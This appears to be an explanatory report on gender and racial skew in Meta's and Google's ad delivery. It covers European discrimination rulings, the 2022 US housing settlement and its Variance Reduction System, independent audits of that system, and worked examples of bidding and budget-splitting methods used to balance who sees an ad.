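If responsibility depends on fault, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a price effect. The frame shop did nothing wrong by advertising to likely customers. The college asked for clicks from anyone, doesn't know what rivals bid, and isn't allowed to buy extra impressions for women. Meta can plausibly reply that it only ran an auction.

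Control is a better test of responsibility than fault. Meta sets the bids, knows the sex of most viewers, and sees the audience as it forms. To keep users interested, it already departs from the highest bid to favour ads it expects them to find relevant, so it can't easily claim that adjusting the auction for equal access would interfere with a neutral market. Baumann and colleagues argue that where the platform does the bidding, changing the bids is the platform's responsibility, not each advertiser's.

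Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people publish. *Discrimination through optimization* concludes that platforms may find it harder to present themselves as neutral publishers, given the evidence that Facebook itself shapes an ad's audience. Advertisers are still responsible for what they control, including an ad's pictures, goal and budget, all of which can change the skew.

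### The European decisions

European authorities have already placed this duty on Meta. The cases began with Global Witness's tests of job ads. A CNN report carried by KVIA lists six countries where the group found similar biases: the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for ads for jobs such as mechanic, while women made up 78.6% of the audience for ads for jobs such as preschool teacher. The findings led to four complaints by Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and the French Fondation des Femmes.

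On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in indirect sex discrimination. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, published by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the ruling. The Institute reasoned that showing job ads to users is a service, so Dutch equal-treatment law applies to the company that provides it. Global Witness's results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut but did not. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to neutralise the effect.

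Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Its opinions, unlike court judgments, are not binding.

France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their sex, and classed this as indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to act, but Meta rejected the ruling.

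The Dutch reasoning, as MediaLaws and Prakken d'Oliveira describe it, is about predictions. MediaLaws traces the problem to an algorithm that learns from clicks, and neither account mentions rivals' bids. The French finding, as Reuters reports it, doesn't separate the effect of predictions from that of rivals' bids. Global Witness's evidence points to predictions or real differences in response, because a higher price for reaching women can't explain ads that went mostly to women.

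Global Witness also asked British regulators to investigate, and a Facebook spokesperson answered that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. This defence, too, concerns predictions. It can't justify a price effect, because the amount a shop will pay to reach a woman doesn't measure her interest in a job.

It is therefore uncertain how a price effect would fare under these rulings. A duty to look for stereotypes might miss it, since comparing one job ad with another can't reveal a skew they all share. The Dutch approach to proof would help a complainant more, because they could present the lopsided audience and leave Meta to explain it. Meta might then argue that women cost more to reach, and the Institute would have to decide whether that is an acceptable reason. The 2022 American settlement avoids this question by comparing the people who saw an ad with those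 eligible to see it, whatever caused the gap.

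## Adding an audience target to the bidding rule

Once someone has chosen an audience target, bidding software can treat it as a second limit alongside the budget. The objective is then no longer neutral, and the software uses two price ceilings, one for each group, instead of a single one.

### Two limits and two bids

Suppose the college again wants as many impressions as its money will buy, but now requires that at least a share t of them go to women. If it buys W impressions among women and M among men, the requirement is W ≥ t(W + M), or

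(1 − t)W − tM ≥ 0.

Each impression shown to a woman adds 1 − t to the left side, and each impression shown to a man subtracts t. Offsetting one impression shown to a man takes one impression shown to a woman when the target is 50%, and three when it is 75%.

In the earlier calculation, λ was the price of the budget limit. The audience limit gets its own price, μ, which is the number of extra impressions the college could win if it could miss the requirement by one unit. With both limits in place, a woman's impression contributes

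v + μ(1 − t) − λp

to the total the software is trying to maximise, and a man's contributes

v − μt − λp,

where v is the value of an impression and p is its price. An impression is worth buying if its contribution is above zero, so the best bids in a second-price auction are

women's bid = (v + μ(1 − t)) / λ

men's bid = (v − μt) / λ.

If women would make up more than t of the audience without the target, μ is zero and both bids return to v/λ, so the target has no effect.

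In the simple market described earlier, the highest rival bid is spread evenly from $0 to $10 CPM for men and from $0 to $20 CPM for women. Each extra dollar on the bid therefore wins 100 more impressions among men but only 50 more among women, so the college must bid twice as much for women as for men to win equal numbers of impressions. With a budget of $1.20, it can bid $5.66 for women and $2.83 for men. It wins 283 impressions from each group, or 566 in all, compared with 600 when it bid $4 for everyone. Here v is 1, μ is 2/3 and 1/λ is $4.24, so the software bids as if an impression shown to a woman were worth 1⅓ and one shown to a man were worth ⅔.

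Other targets give these results for the same $1.20:

| Women's share | Men's bid (CPM) | Women's bid (CPM) | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no target) | $4.00 | $4.00 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 40% | $3.56 | $4.75 | 356 | 238 | 594 |
| 50% | $2.83 | $5.66 | 283 | 283 | 566 |
| 60% | $2.09 | $6.27 | 209 | 313 | 522 |

The college loses few impressions by making a small correction. Raising women's share from 33% to 40% loses 6 impressions, but going from 40% to 50% loses another 28, and from 50% to 60% another 44. When both bids are $4, the most expensive impressions the college buys cost the same for each sex, so it loses almost nothing by replacing a man's impression with a woman's. At parity, giving up the man's impression saves 0.28 cents, while buying the woman's costs 0.57 cents.

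The college could also balance its audience by changing only one bid. If it kept bidding $4 for women and cut its bid for men to $2, it would win 200 impressions from each group, but it would reach no more women than before and leave half its budget unspent. If it kept bidding $4 for men and raised its bid for women to $8, it would win 400 from each but spend $2.40, twice its budget. Changing both bids, as the formula does, uses the whole budget and wins 83 more impressions from women than before. Winning 300 from each, which would keep the total at 600, would cost $1.35, or 15 cents over budget.

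When the goal is clicks, v is each person's predicted chance of clicking, and the formula adds the same amount to it for every woman. Suppose that amount is a third of a percentage point. The software then bids for a woman with a 0.5% chance of clicking as if her chance were 0.83%, and for a woman with a 2% chance as if it were 2.33%. Multiplying every woman's bid by the same factor could also reach the target, but it would give the biggest increase to the women for whom the software already bid most, and it would usually win fewer clicks.

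Advertisers often can't use this rule themselves. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for software developers updated in May 2026, states that ads for housing, jobs and financial products must include all genders in their audience, and that the advertisers "cannot use bid multipliers", which would let them bid more for some people than for others. Meta can still adjust the bids on their behalf, and in 2022 it agreed to do so for housing ads in the United States.

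### The 2022 settlement

The case began with a complaint that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed against Facebook in 2018. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed a settlement at the same time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first case in which the United States challenged algorithmic bias under that law. The government objected to Meta's targeting options, to a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to the delivery process.

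In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 civil penalty and to stop using the similar-users tool for housing ads. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring each housing ad's audience closer to the ad's eligible audience in sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

The settlement gives more weight to people who see more ads. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ads, of any kind, that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the past 30 days. Suppose the college rents out rooms and advertises one on Facebook. The ad's eligible audience contains 500 men, who each saw 200 ads in the past 30 days, and 500 women, who each saw 300. The men account for 100,000 of the 250,000 ads, so the target audience is 40% men and 60% women.

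This weighting makes the target follow the supply of ad slots, which depends on how much people use Meta's platforms. Rivals' bids affect which ads fill those slots but not how many there are. A skew caused by high bids to reach women therefore counts against the system just as much as one caused by its predictions.

Timmaraju and colleagues, the Meta engineers who described the system, give several reasons for choosing this baseline. It doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms, and Meta already restricts the targeting that defines it. The ads also stay reasonably relevant because advertisers still choose their audience. The engineers argue that matching the baseline gives qualified people an equal chance if an advertiser's targeting is treated as a test of who qualifies. If the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested, matching the baseline is closer to statistical parity.

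Meta then compares each group's eligible ratio, E, with its delivery ratio, D, which is its share of the ad's impressions:

variance = ½ Σ |E − D|

If 55% of the impressions for the college's room ad went to men and 45% to women, the variance would be ½(|0.40 − 0.55| + |0.60 − 0.45|) = 0.15, or 15%. To match the target of 40% men and 60% women, 15% of the impressions would have to move from men to women.

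For race, the sum covers Black users, Hispanic users, white users and everyone else. If their eligible ratios were 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and their delivery ratios were 12%, 18%, 62% and 8%, the gaps would add up to 24 points and the variance would be half that, 12%.

The settlement doesn't require every ad to have a low variance. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10% or no more than 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages during that year. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance, gives the results for May to August 2024:

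| Ads and variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions: sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions: sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions: race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions: race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions: sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
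| At least 300 impressions: sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions: race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions: race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, although about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 10%. Some tolerance for small ads is reasonable. If Meta showed an ad to 300 people chosen at random from an evenly divided audience, the variance by sex would exceed 5% about 8% of the time. With 1,000 people, that would happen about 0.2% of the time.

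### How Meta adjusts the bids

When a housing ad enters an auction, the VRS can multiply the bid part of the ad's total value, but not the quality score, before Meta picks a winner. Meta designed the system to work without knowing any individual's sex or race, so it can't simply raise the bid for every woman whenever women's share is too low.

The controller, which decides whether to raise the bid or leave it alone, instead receives an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the person) and information on which groups are currently below or above their eligible ratio. In another version, the controller lowers the bid instead of leaving it alone.

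Meta trains the controller on past auctions by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. Each impression for a group below its target adds a point to the reward, and each impression for a group above its target subtracts one. If women are below target and men are above it, seven impressions for women and three for men give a reward of 4. The controller learns to raise bids for people whose embeddings resemble those of the under-served group. Meta trains separate controllers for sex and race and combines them with a set of rules.

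The feedback is slow and imprecise. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas, counts impressions in batches, and adds random noise to the counts. Adding noise, a technique called differential privacy, makes it hard to tell which group any one person belongs to.

The target is more expensive to meet when the bidder doesn't know each person's sex. Suppose the college's software in the simple market has to guess, and is right about 80% of the people it labels women and 80% of those it labels men. To reach equal numbers of women and men, it has to bid 3.5 times as much for the people it labels women, about $5.97 against $1.71. It wins 256 impressions from each sex, or 512 in all, compared with 566 when it knows everyone's sex, because some of its high bids go to men and some women get only the low bid.

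Timmaraju and colleagues report that the system significantly reduced variance in tests on Meta's live platforms, and that Meta then applied it to housing ads for all US users. In January 2023, Meta's head of civil rights, Roy Austin, promised to extend it to job and credit ads over the following year (TipRanks, *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*).

### What the outside reviewer could check

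Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays its fees. For every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta sends Guidehouse a coded identifier, the number of potential and actual impressions for each group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the impression counts Meta supplied.

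Guidehouse did not have data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test Meta's process. It found that Meta's method of sampling the eligible audience was consistent with random selection. The coverage figures were sensitive to the probability threshold Meta uses to assign people to a race, and the privacy noise could also affect them. In the real data, some samples were too small, and Meta left out some impressions, such as those for people whose sex or postal area it didn't know. Guidehouse calculated that these two problems could not have changed the result, because Meta had exceeded its targets by more than their combined effect.

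The settlement let Guidehouse request any information it considered necessary, with the court settling disputes as a last resort, but Guidehouse's task was only to verify the coverage figures. Imana and colleagues point out in their external evaluation of the VRS that Guidehouse received no information about costs, so it could not tell whether advertisers were paying more or reaching fewer people.

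### Running the same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested this from outside Meta by running pairs of identical ads, one with the VRS and one without. They switched the VRS on by labelling non-housing ads as housing. They couldn't switch it off for real housing ads, because Meta may reject housing ads that advertisers don't declare.

They used six ads. One was for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, and one was for golf, which they expected it to show mainly to white men. The others were for two universities, insurance and a financial product. For each ad, they ran three pairs to measure race and three to measure sex, for a total of 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20 for 24 hours, a goal of sending traffic to a website, and an audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white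 women. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions each.

The racial variance was above 10% in all 18 runs without the VRS. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 runs and below 5% in 15 of them. The tests on sex were less informative because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 runs without the VRS.

Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS. This gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. The method is somewhat circular, because if the system had consistently steered every ad toward the wrong audience, that audience would have become the baseline and the system would still have seemed to work.

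A separate check makes this unlikely. The voter lists contained equal numbers from each group, but Meta couldn't match every name to an account. Meta's estimates of the matched audiences' sizes imply they were about 43% Black and 45% men, very close to the researchers' baseline. This check counts people instead of weighting them by the ads they saw, so it supports the baseline without confirming it exactly.

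The two ads in each pair also ran on separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Some of the difference between them could therefore come from differences in the people or the competing advertisers, but chance differences of this kind are unlikely to have produced the same result in all 18 racial comparisons. Imana and colleagues inferred race from location and didn't repeat the tests with the regions reversed, but they cite earlier work in which reversing the regions made little difference.

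### Fewer people for the same money

The VRS reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since both ads in a pair had the same budget. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, reaching each person costs about 11% more.

The bidding formula predicts some loss. In the simple market, parity reduced the college's impressions by about 6% when the software identified everyone's sex correctly and by 15% when it did so 80% of the time. These figures are only loosely comparable with those of Imana and colleagues, who measured people reached and whose ads began with different skews.

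The size of the loss is less certain than the reduction in racial variance. A difference of around 10% between separate audiences could more easily arise by chance, and the housing label triggers Meta's targeting limits as well as the VRS. These limits probably didn't reduce the variance, because Meta applies similar ones to job and credit ads, where the researchers found a much weaker effect. But they can't tell from their results whether the label affected costs other than through the VRS.

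The ads were also small and ran for only a day, and the researchers noticed that the VRS took a few hours to have an effect. A longer campaign would give it more time to correct an early skew. Such a campaign might cost more or less per person, so the 12% figure isn't a reliable estimate for a large landlord's month-long campaign.

Imana and colleagues corrected an error in the evaluation's original figures for men's reach and costs, and state that the correction doesn't affect their conclusions. In the corrected results for the hair product, which they examined in most detail, both groups lost reach in four of six comparisons. In a fifth, one group lost substantial reach and the other had no matching gain.

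The formula suggests that this may have been avoidable. In the simple market, the under-served group always gains when the budget stays the same, even when the software has to guess people's sex. A loss for both groups therefore suggests that the system spent the money inefficiently or that the two audiences in a pair happened to differ in price. Chance could explain some of these results, since each comparison involved a single pair of ads. But Imana and colleagues found that splitting the same budget between groups reached more people than the VRS did, which suggests that part of the loss comes from Meta's design.

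For job and credit ads, the researchers ran the hair-product ad again under each label on three audiences:

| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The job and credit versions still had a variance above 10%. The test used only one ad, but the results were consistent across audiences. Meta extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily and doesn't have to meet the settlement's targets for them. This matters for job seekers, because an employer could reasonably assume that Meta corrects job ads as strongly as housing ads.

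### Gaps in the settlement's terms

An ad can meet the settlement's targets without reaching more people from the under-served group, because the targets are based on impressions. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half the impressions go to women, and the variance is zero if women make up half the eligible audience. Meta's limits on how often people see the same advertiser make this extreme case unlikely, but milder versions are common. In the bookkeeping campaign at the start, women received 40% of the impressions but made up 25% of the people reached. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring the variance by reach instead.

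Each ad also counts equally toward coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta has to keep racial variance at or below 10% for 81% of its larger housing ads, and nothing prevents it from choosing the biggest campaigns as the exceptions. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas exempting 19% of ads at random would exempt only about 19% of impressions.

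This calculation shows what the terms allow, not what Meta did, and housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones. In the figures that Guidehouse checked, coverage was slightly higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that included smaller ads. This is weak evidence that Meta did not favour small campaigns, because an ad with 1,001 impressions is still small. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes, which would settle whether small campaigns are favoured.

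The settlement doesn't require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions either, so it permits levelling down, such as cutting the college's bid for men to $2 and leaving its bid for women at $4. The cost results suggest that Meta's system does something different, because cutting the men's bid would lower the average price from $2.00 to $1.50 CPM, whereas the VRS made people more expensive to reach. The more likely problem is that the system buys expensive impressions with the advertiser's fixed budget. Requiring a minimum number of impressions would help in either case, provided Meta paid the difference.

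*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a June explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the VRS covers only sex and race, not combinations of the two. Suppose the eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, who all see the same number of ads. If an ad reached equal numbers of Black women and white men but no Black men or white women, it would have zero variance by sex and by race. The Fair Housing Act also covers characteristics such as disability, religion and national origin, which the VRS does not measure.

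### After June 2026

The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026. The parties could have asked the court to change that date, but the docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse published in November 2025 had no entries after January 2023. Unless they agreed to an extension in the final months, Meta no longer has to run the VRS, meet the coverage targets or pay a reviewer.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS in late 2026. Its guide to special ad categories, which it updated five weeks before the term ended, describes the limits on targeting but doesn't mention the VRS. The latest review on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page covers May to August 2024. Advertisers might not notice if Meta switched the system off, because Meta never told them how it was changing their bids. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired test and checking whether the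 housing label still reduces the racial skew.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The Justice Department promised not to sue over these practices during the term of the settlement, and it gave up claims it had as of June 2022. It could still sue over how Meta delivers housing ads now, although federal agencies have had orders since April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

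## Splitting the budget by group

An advertiser that can't rely on the platform to balance its audience can sometimes do so itself. It replaces a single campaign with several, each aimed at one group with its own budget, and moves money between them as prices change. This requires no change to the auction and no knowledge of rivals' bids.

### Dividing $1.20 between two campaigns

In the simple market, suppose the college runs one campaign for men and one for women, each with a budget of $0.60. The men's campaign can afford to bid $3.46 CPM and wins 346 impressions. The women's campaign loses more auctions at any given bid, so it spends more slowly and can afford to bid $4.90, but it wins only 245 impressions. Men are now 59% of the audience instead of 67%. The split reduces the skew but doesn't remove it, because the same budget buys fewer impressions among women than among men.

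To reach parity, the college spends $0.40 on men and $0.80 on women, which buys 283 impressions from each group. The bids that use up those budgets are $2.83 and $5.66, the same as under the bidding rule with an audience target. Each campaign still has the neutral objective of getting the most impressions for its money, and the college pursues balance only through the sizes of the two budgets.

The college doesn't know the market in advance, so it has to find those budgets by trial. One simple method is to divide each day's money in proportion to what an impression from each group cost the day before:

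| Day | Men's budget | Women's budget | Men's impressions | Women's impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.60 | 346 | 245 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.70 | 315 | 265 |
| 3 | $0.45 | $0.75 | 299 | 274 |
| 4 | $0.42 | $0.78 | 291 | 279 |

Each adjustment roughly halves the gap. One adjustment can't close it because the women's campaign has to bid higher to spend more, which raises its average CPM from $2.45 on day 1 to $2.79 on day 4. In a real market, rivals also change their bids, so the need to adjust never quite ends. A small advertiser should adjust less often than daily to avoid reacting to chance variation.

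Some of Meta's budget settings would undo this split. According to Meta's developer guide *Advantage Campaign Budget*, the setting of that name moves a shared budget in real time to whichever ad sets (parts of a campaign with their own audiences) offer the best results. In the college's market, it would spend $0.80 on men and $0.40 on women, reversing the split that gives parity and bringing back the original skew. The college would have to switch it off and give each ad set its own budget. A milder option, which Meta's *Ads and Commerce* describes, lets up to 20% of an ad set's daily budget go to others in the same campaign. If 16 of the women's 80 cents went to the men's ad set, the college would win 335 impressions from men and 253 from women.

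Splitting the budget works best when the target for each group and the campaigns' goal are measured in the same unit. If the college wanted equal clicks from men and women, two campaigns set to maximize clicks, with the right budgets, would again produce the best possible bids. If it wanted equal impressions but set both campaigns to maximize clicks, it would get somewhat fewer clicks than it could, because each campaign would scale all its bids by the same factor.

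### Aiming at the right people

A split also depends on each campaign reaching its intended group. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, found this difficult. They ran Facebook ads for Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, where residents were voting on which public projects to fund. The cities wanted the voters to resemble the adult population in race and age. A survey after the vote showed who had come through each ad.

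In Durham, the researchers began with Facebook's categories, such as an interest in African American culture. Black residents were 37% of the population but cast only 21% of the votes produced by the campaign targeted this way. No split of the budget could have raised the overall share to 37%, because that share is an average across campaigns and can't reach 37% if every campaign falls short of it. The campaign for the general population produced more Black votes per dollar than the targeted one.

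Gelauff and colleagues then uploaded the names of Black voters from the state's public register, and the share rose to 69%. When they asked Facebook to find people similar to those on the Durham list, the share dropped back to 21%, although that figure comes from few responses. In Greensboro they used lists of voters by age, which were over 90% accurate. Voter lists leave out everyone who isn't registered to vote, so in Greensboro the researchers added a campaign for the remaining residents. This let those people see the ad, but the researchers had less control over the mix.

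They also aimed for equal outcomes instead of equal impressions, which requires a more uneven budget split. Votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the list of Black voters and the list of everyone else. Splitting the budget by race did not balance the votes by gender. Women were 55% of the names on the list of voters who weren't Black, but they cast 86% of the votes from it.

### Too many groups for one budget

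To balance race, age and sex together, Gelauff and colleagues needed 12 groups (two races, three age bands and two sexes). A separate campaign for each group would give the most control, but small campaigns seem to cost more. The researchers spent about $100 a day advertising to Greensboro's list of Black voters, then divided the list at random into four and spent $25 a day on each part. The average cost per click rose and varied more. The full list performed much as before when they returned to it, so the audience hadn't grown tired of the ad. Because the tests ran one after another, the market may have changed between them, but to explain the results it would also have had to change back.

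Their solution is to put several groups into each campaign. If a campaign spends the same amount on every person on its list, then

votes from a group = spending per person × people in the group × votes per dollar from the group.

This gives the spending per person each group needs to reach its fair share of the vote. The algorithm sorts the groups by that figure, puts groups with similar needs into the same campaign, and funds each campaign at the level its most expensive group requires. It may leave out a group that costs too much.

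In a simulation with Greensboro's data, four campaigns brought 11 of the 12 groups up to their full share of the vote, at $34 a vote. Two campaigns did so for only nine groups, at $44 a vote. When the target was lowered to 70% of a fair share, four campaigns could reach it for all 12 groups, at $25 a vote. These costs are rough because the researchers assumed one vote for any group that had cast none, and because Facebook's actual spending on a group ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6 times what an even split would give it. In a live campaign, they suggest recalculating votes per dollar from time to time and then redrawing the groupings and budgets.

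### Four equal budgets against Meta's system

Imana and colleagues used a much cruder split as a baseline for judging Meta's correction system, which adjusts bids on housing ads. They gave $5 each to campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, again using voter lists. They also ran the same ad as a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They repeated this with the six ads from their test of the system, for another 36 comparisons.

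In the vast majority of cases, splitting the budget by group reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Imana and colleagues never adjusted the budgets, and they offer the split as evidence that Meta could do better, not as a finished remedy.

Part of the advantage probably comes from better information. The voter lists give each person's race and sex, while Meta's bidding software must infer them from indirect signals. In the college's market, software that predicts sex with 80% accuracy and aims for parity wins 256 impressions from women, slightly more than the 245 from an equal split. At 70% accuracy, it wins only 220 from each sex, and the equal split is better for both. Poor predictions alone could therefore explain why every group gained, but so could wasteful bidding by Meta's system.

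### A state agency's search ads

Corpus and Koenecke tried splitting the budget for the state agency's Google Search ads, which were aimed at people starting businesses. The agency cared about balance because women own only 39% of American businesses. Its two original campaigns, one optimized for clicks and the other for conversions (further clicks on the website), each had an average budget of $65 a day.

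Splitting a budget by sex is more complicated on Google, which lists some users' sex as "unknown". Campaigns include these users by default, according to Google's *About demographic targeting*, and *Exclude demographic segments* warns that excluding them may hide an ad from a substantial number of people. An agency that serves every resident has good reason to keep them, but advertisers can't target a campaign at unknown users alone.

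Corpus and Koenecke worked around this with four campaigns in two pairs. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and users of unknown sex. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women and users of unknown sex. Each pair covered everybody without overlap. Alternating the pairs by day and hour kept users of unknown sex from always drawing on the same sex's budget. Men's and women's campaigns got equal budgets throughout.

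The table gives men's share among users whose sex Google had inferred, with 99% confidence intervals for impressions:

| | Original campaign | One sex only | One sex plus unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking clicks: spending | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Seeking clicks: impressions | 55.0% (54.8–55.4%) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4%) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1%) |
| Seeking conversions: impressions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1%) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3%) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1%) |

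In the campaign that sought clicks, targeting one sex at a time removed about half the skew. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that at the original campaign's scale this would mean over 4,000 more women. Including users of unknown sex would add only about 400. They say this version also reduced skew, but its interval for impressions contains the original 55.0% and excludes 50%, so it made no detectable difference to who saw the ad.

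In the campaign that sought conversions, targeting men and women separately with equal budgets turned a slight female majority into a larger male one. An undivided campaign can spend more on women if they are more likely to use the website. Equal budgets prevent that, and women still cost more to reach. With users of unknown sex included, men's share was 49.4%, which is consistent with parity but also with no change.

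In both campaigns, single-sex targeting cost the most per 1,000 impressions. In the campaign that sought clicks, men received 49.9% of the money and 52.2% of the impressions under this approach, which implies that impressions shown to women cost about 10% more. At those prices, equal impressions would have required spending about 52% of the budget on women. The agency in effect went no further than day 1 of the college's table, and Corpus and Koenecke conclude that budgets need continual updating.

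Including unknown users lowered the cost and narrowed the price gap between men and women. It also weakens control over the balance of men and women, and the simple market shows why. Suppose the market has another 1,000 slots for unknown users, with the highest rival bid between $0 and $10 CPM. The college runs a campaign for men and unknown users one day and one for women and unknown users the next, with $0.60 for each. The first wins 245 impressions from men and 245 from unknown users, and the second wins 141 from women and 283 from unknown users. Women now cost 15% more than men on average instead of 41%, because both campaigns can bid less and still spend their money. But men are now 63% of the viewers whose sex is known, up from 59% when each campaign targeted only one sex.

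The comparison with the original campaigns is weaker than the intervals suggest. The original campaigns ran for 31 weeks from April to November 2024, while the split ran for six weeks in January and February 2025, when rivals may have been bidding differently. The difference between the two kinds of split is better evidence, because both ran over the same weeks. Nobody knows the sex of the unknown users, so Corpus and Koenecke ran simulations that assumed what share of them were men. The version including these users usually still came out closer to parity than the original, but the estimates of skew rose when the assumed share was 58%.

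### Whether splitting is cheap

Imana and colleagues present splitting as cheaper than Meta's correction system, while Corpus and Koenecke report that it costs substantially more than an ad that ignores sex, so both can be right. In the college's original market, one campaign for everyone wins 600 impressions, an equal split wins 591, and exact parity wins 566. If the college has to guess each person's group and is right 80% of the time, a campaign that aims for parity wins only 512.

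By those figures, an equal split adds almost no cost, which doesn't fit the agency's experience. Users of unknown sex may partly explain the difference. With the extra 1,000 slots in the market, a single campaign for everyone would win 775 impressions for $1.20. Single-sex campaigns can't use those slots, so a split budget still wins 591. Its average cost per impression is 31% higher, and nearly all of the increase comes from giving up users of unknown sex. Facebook leaves at most 1% of viewers uncategorised by sex, so this added cost should be much smaller there. The extra cost of small campaigns may explain some of the remaining difference.

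The cost of a split also depends on the gap between the groups' prices. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, ran separate English and Spanish search ads in San Diego County for a service that helps people apply for food benefits. An application through the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign when Google's bidding software was set to maximize conversions, and 1.4 times as much when it was set to target a particular cost per conversion.

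With the more expensive goal and about $400 a day, spending everything on English ads brought in applications from 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers a day. Spending it all on Spanish ads brought in applications from 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers. Ads in one language can reach speakers of the other because some Spanish speakers search in English and some households share a computer. About 23% of the county's poor adults mainly speak Spanish. If results change in proportion to spending, as Koenecke and colleagues assume, getting 23% of applications from Spanish speakers would require spending about 42% of the budget on Spanish ads and would reduce the daily total from 39 applications to 31. The true loss may be smaller, because a campaign that buys its cheapest opportunities first gets more from each early dollar than from later ones.

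### When an advertiser can't split

In the United States, advertisers often can't split budgets by group for the ads where a balanced audience matters most, because platforms bar targeting by sex in ads for jobs, housing and credit. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget itself. It already estimates the necessary traits, and it already divides budgets automatically for advertisers who want the most results.

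Google has also had to restrict advertisers' use of the "unknown" gender category. Search Engine Land's *A Google Ads setting allowed advertisers to exclude people of ‘unknown gender’* reports that employers, landlords and lenders could use the setting to keep ads from non-binary people, and that Google promised to stop advertisers from targeting or excluding the category. Google's help pages still explain how to exclude unknown users, so the restriction presumably applies only to sensitive ads.

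A limit on bids can make a split ineffective even where targeting is legal. Google's advertising grants for non-profit organisations cap the price of a click at $2.00, and Corpus and Koenecke want the cap removed because it shuts out groups that cost more to reach. If the college couldn't bid above $4 CPM, its women's campaign would win 200 impressions and leave half of its $0.80 unspent, so moving more money into it wouldn't win any more impressions. Where the rules allow it, Google also lets advertisers bid more for one group while showing the ad to everyone. This comes closer to the rule with two price ceilings and keeps users whose group is unknown in the audience.

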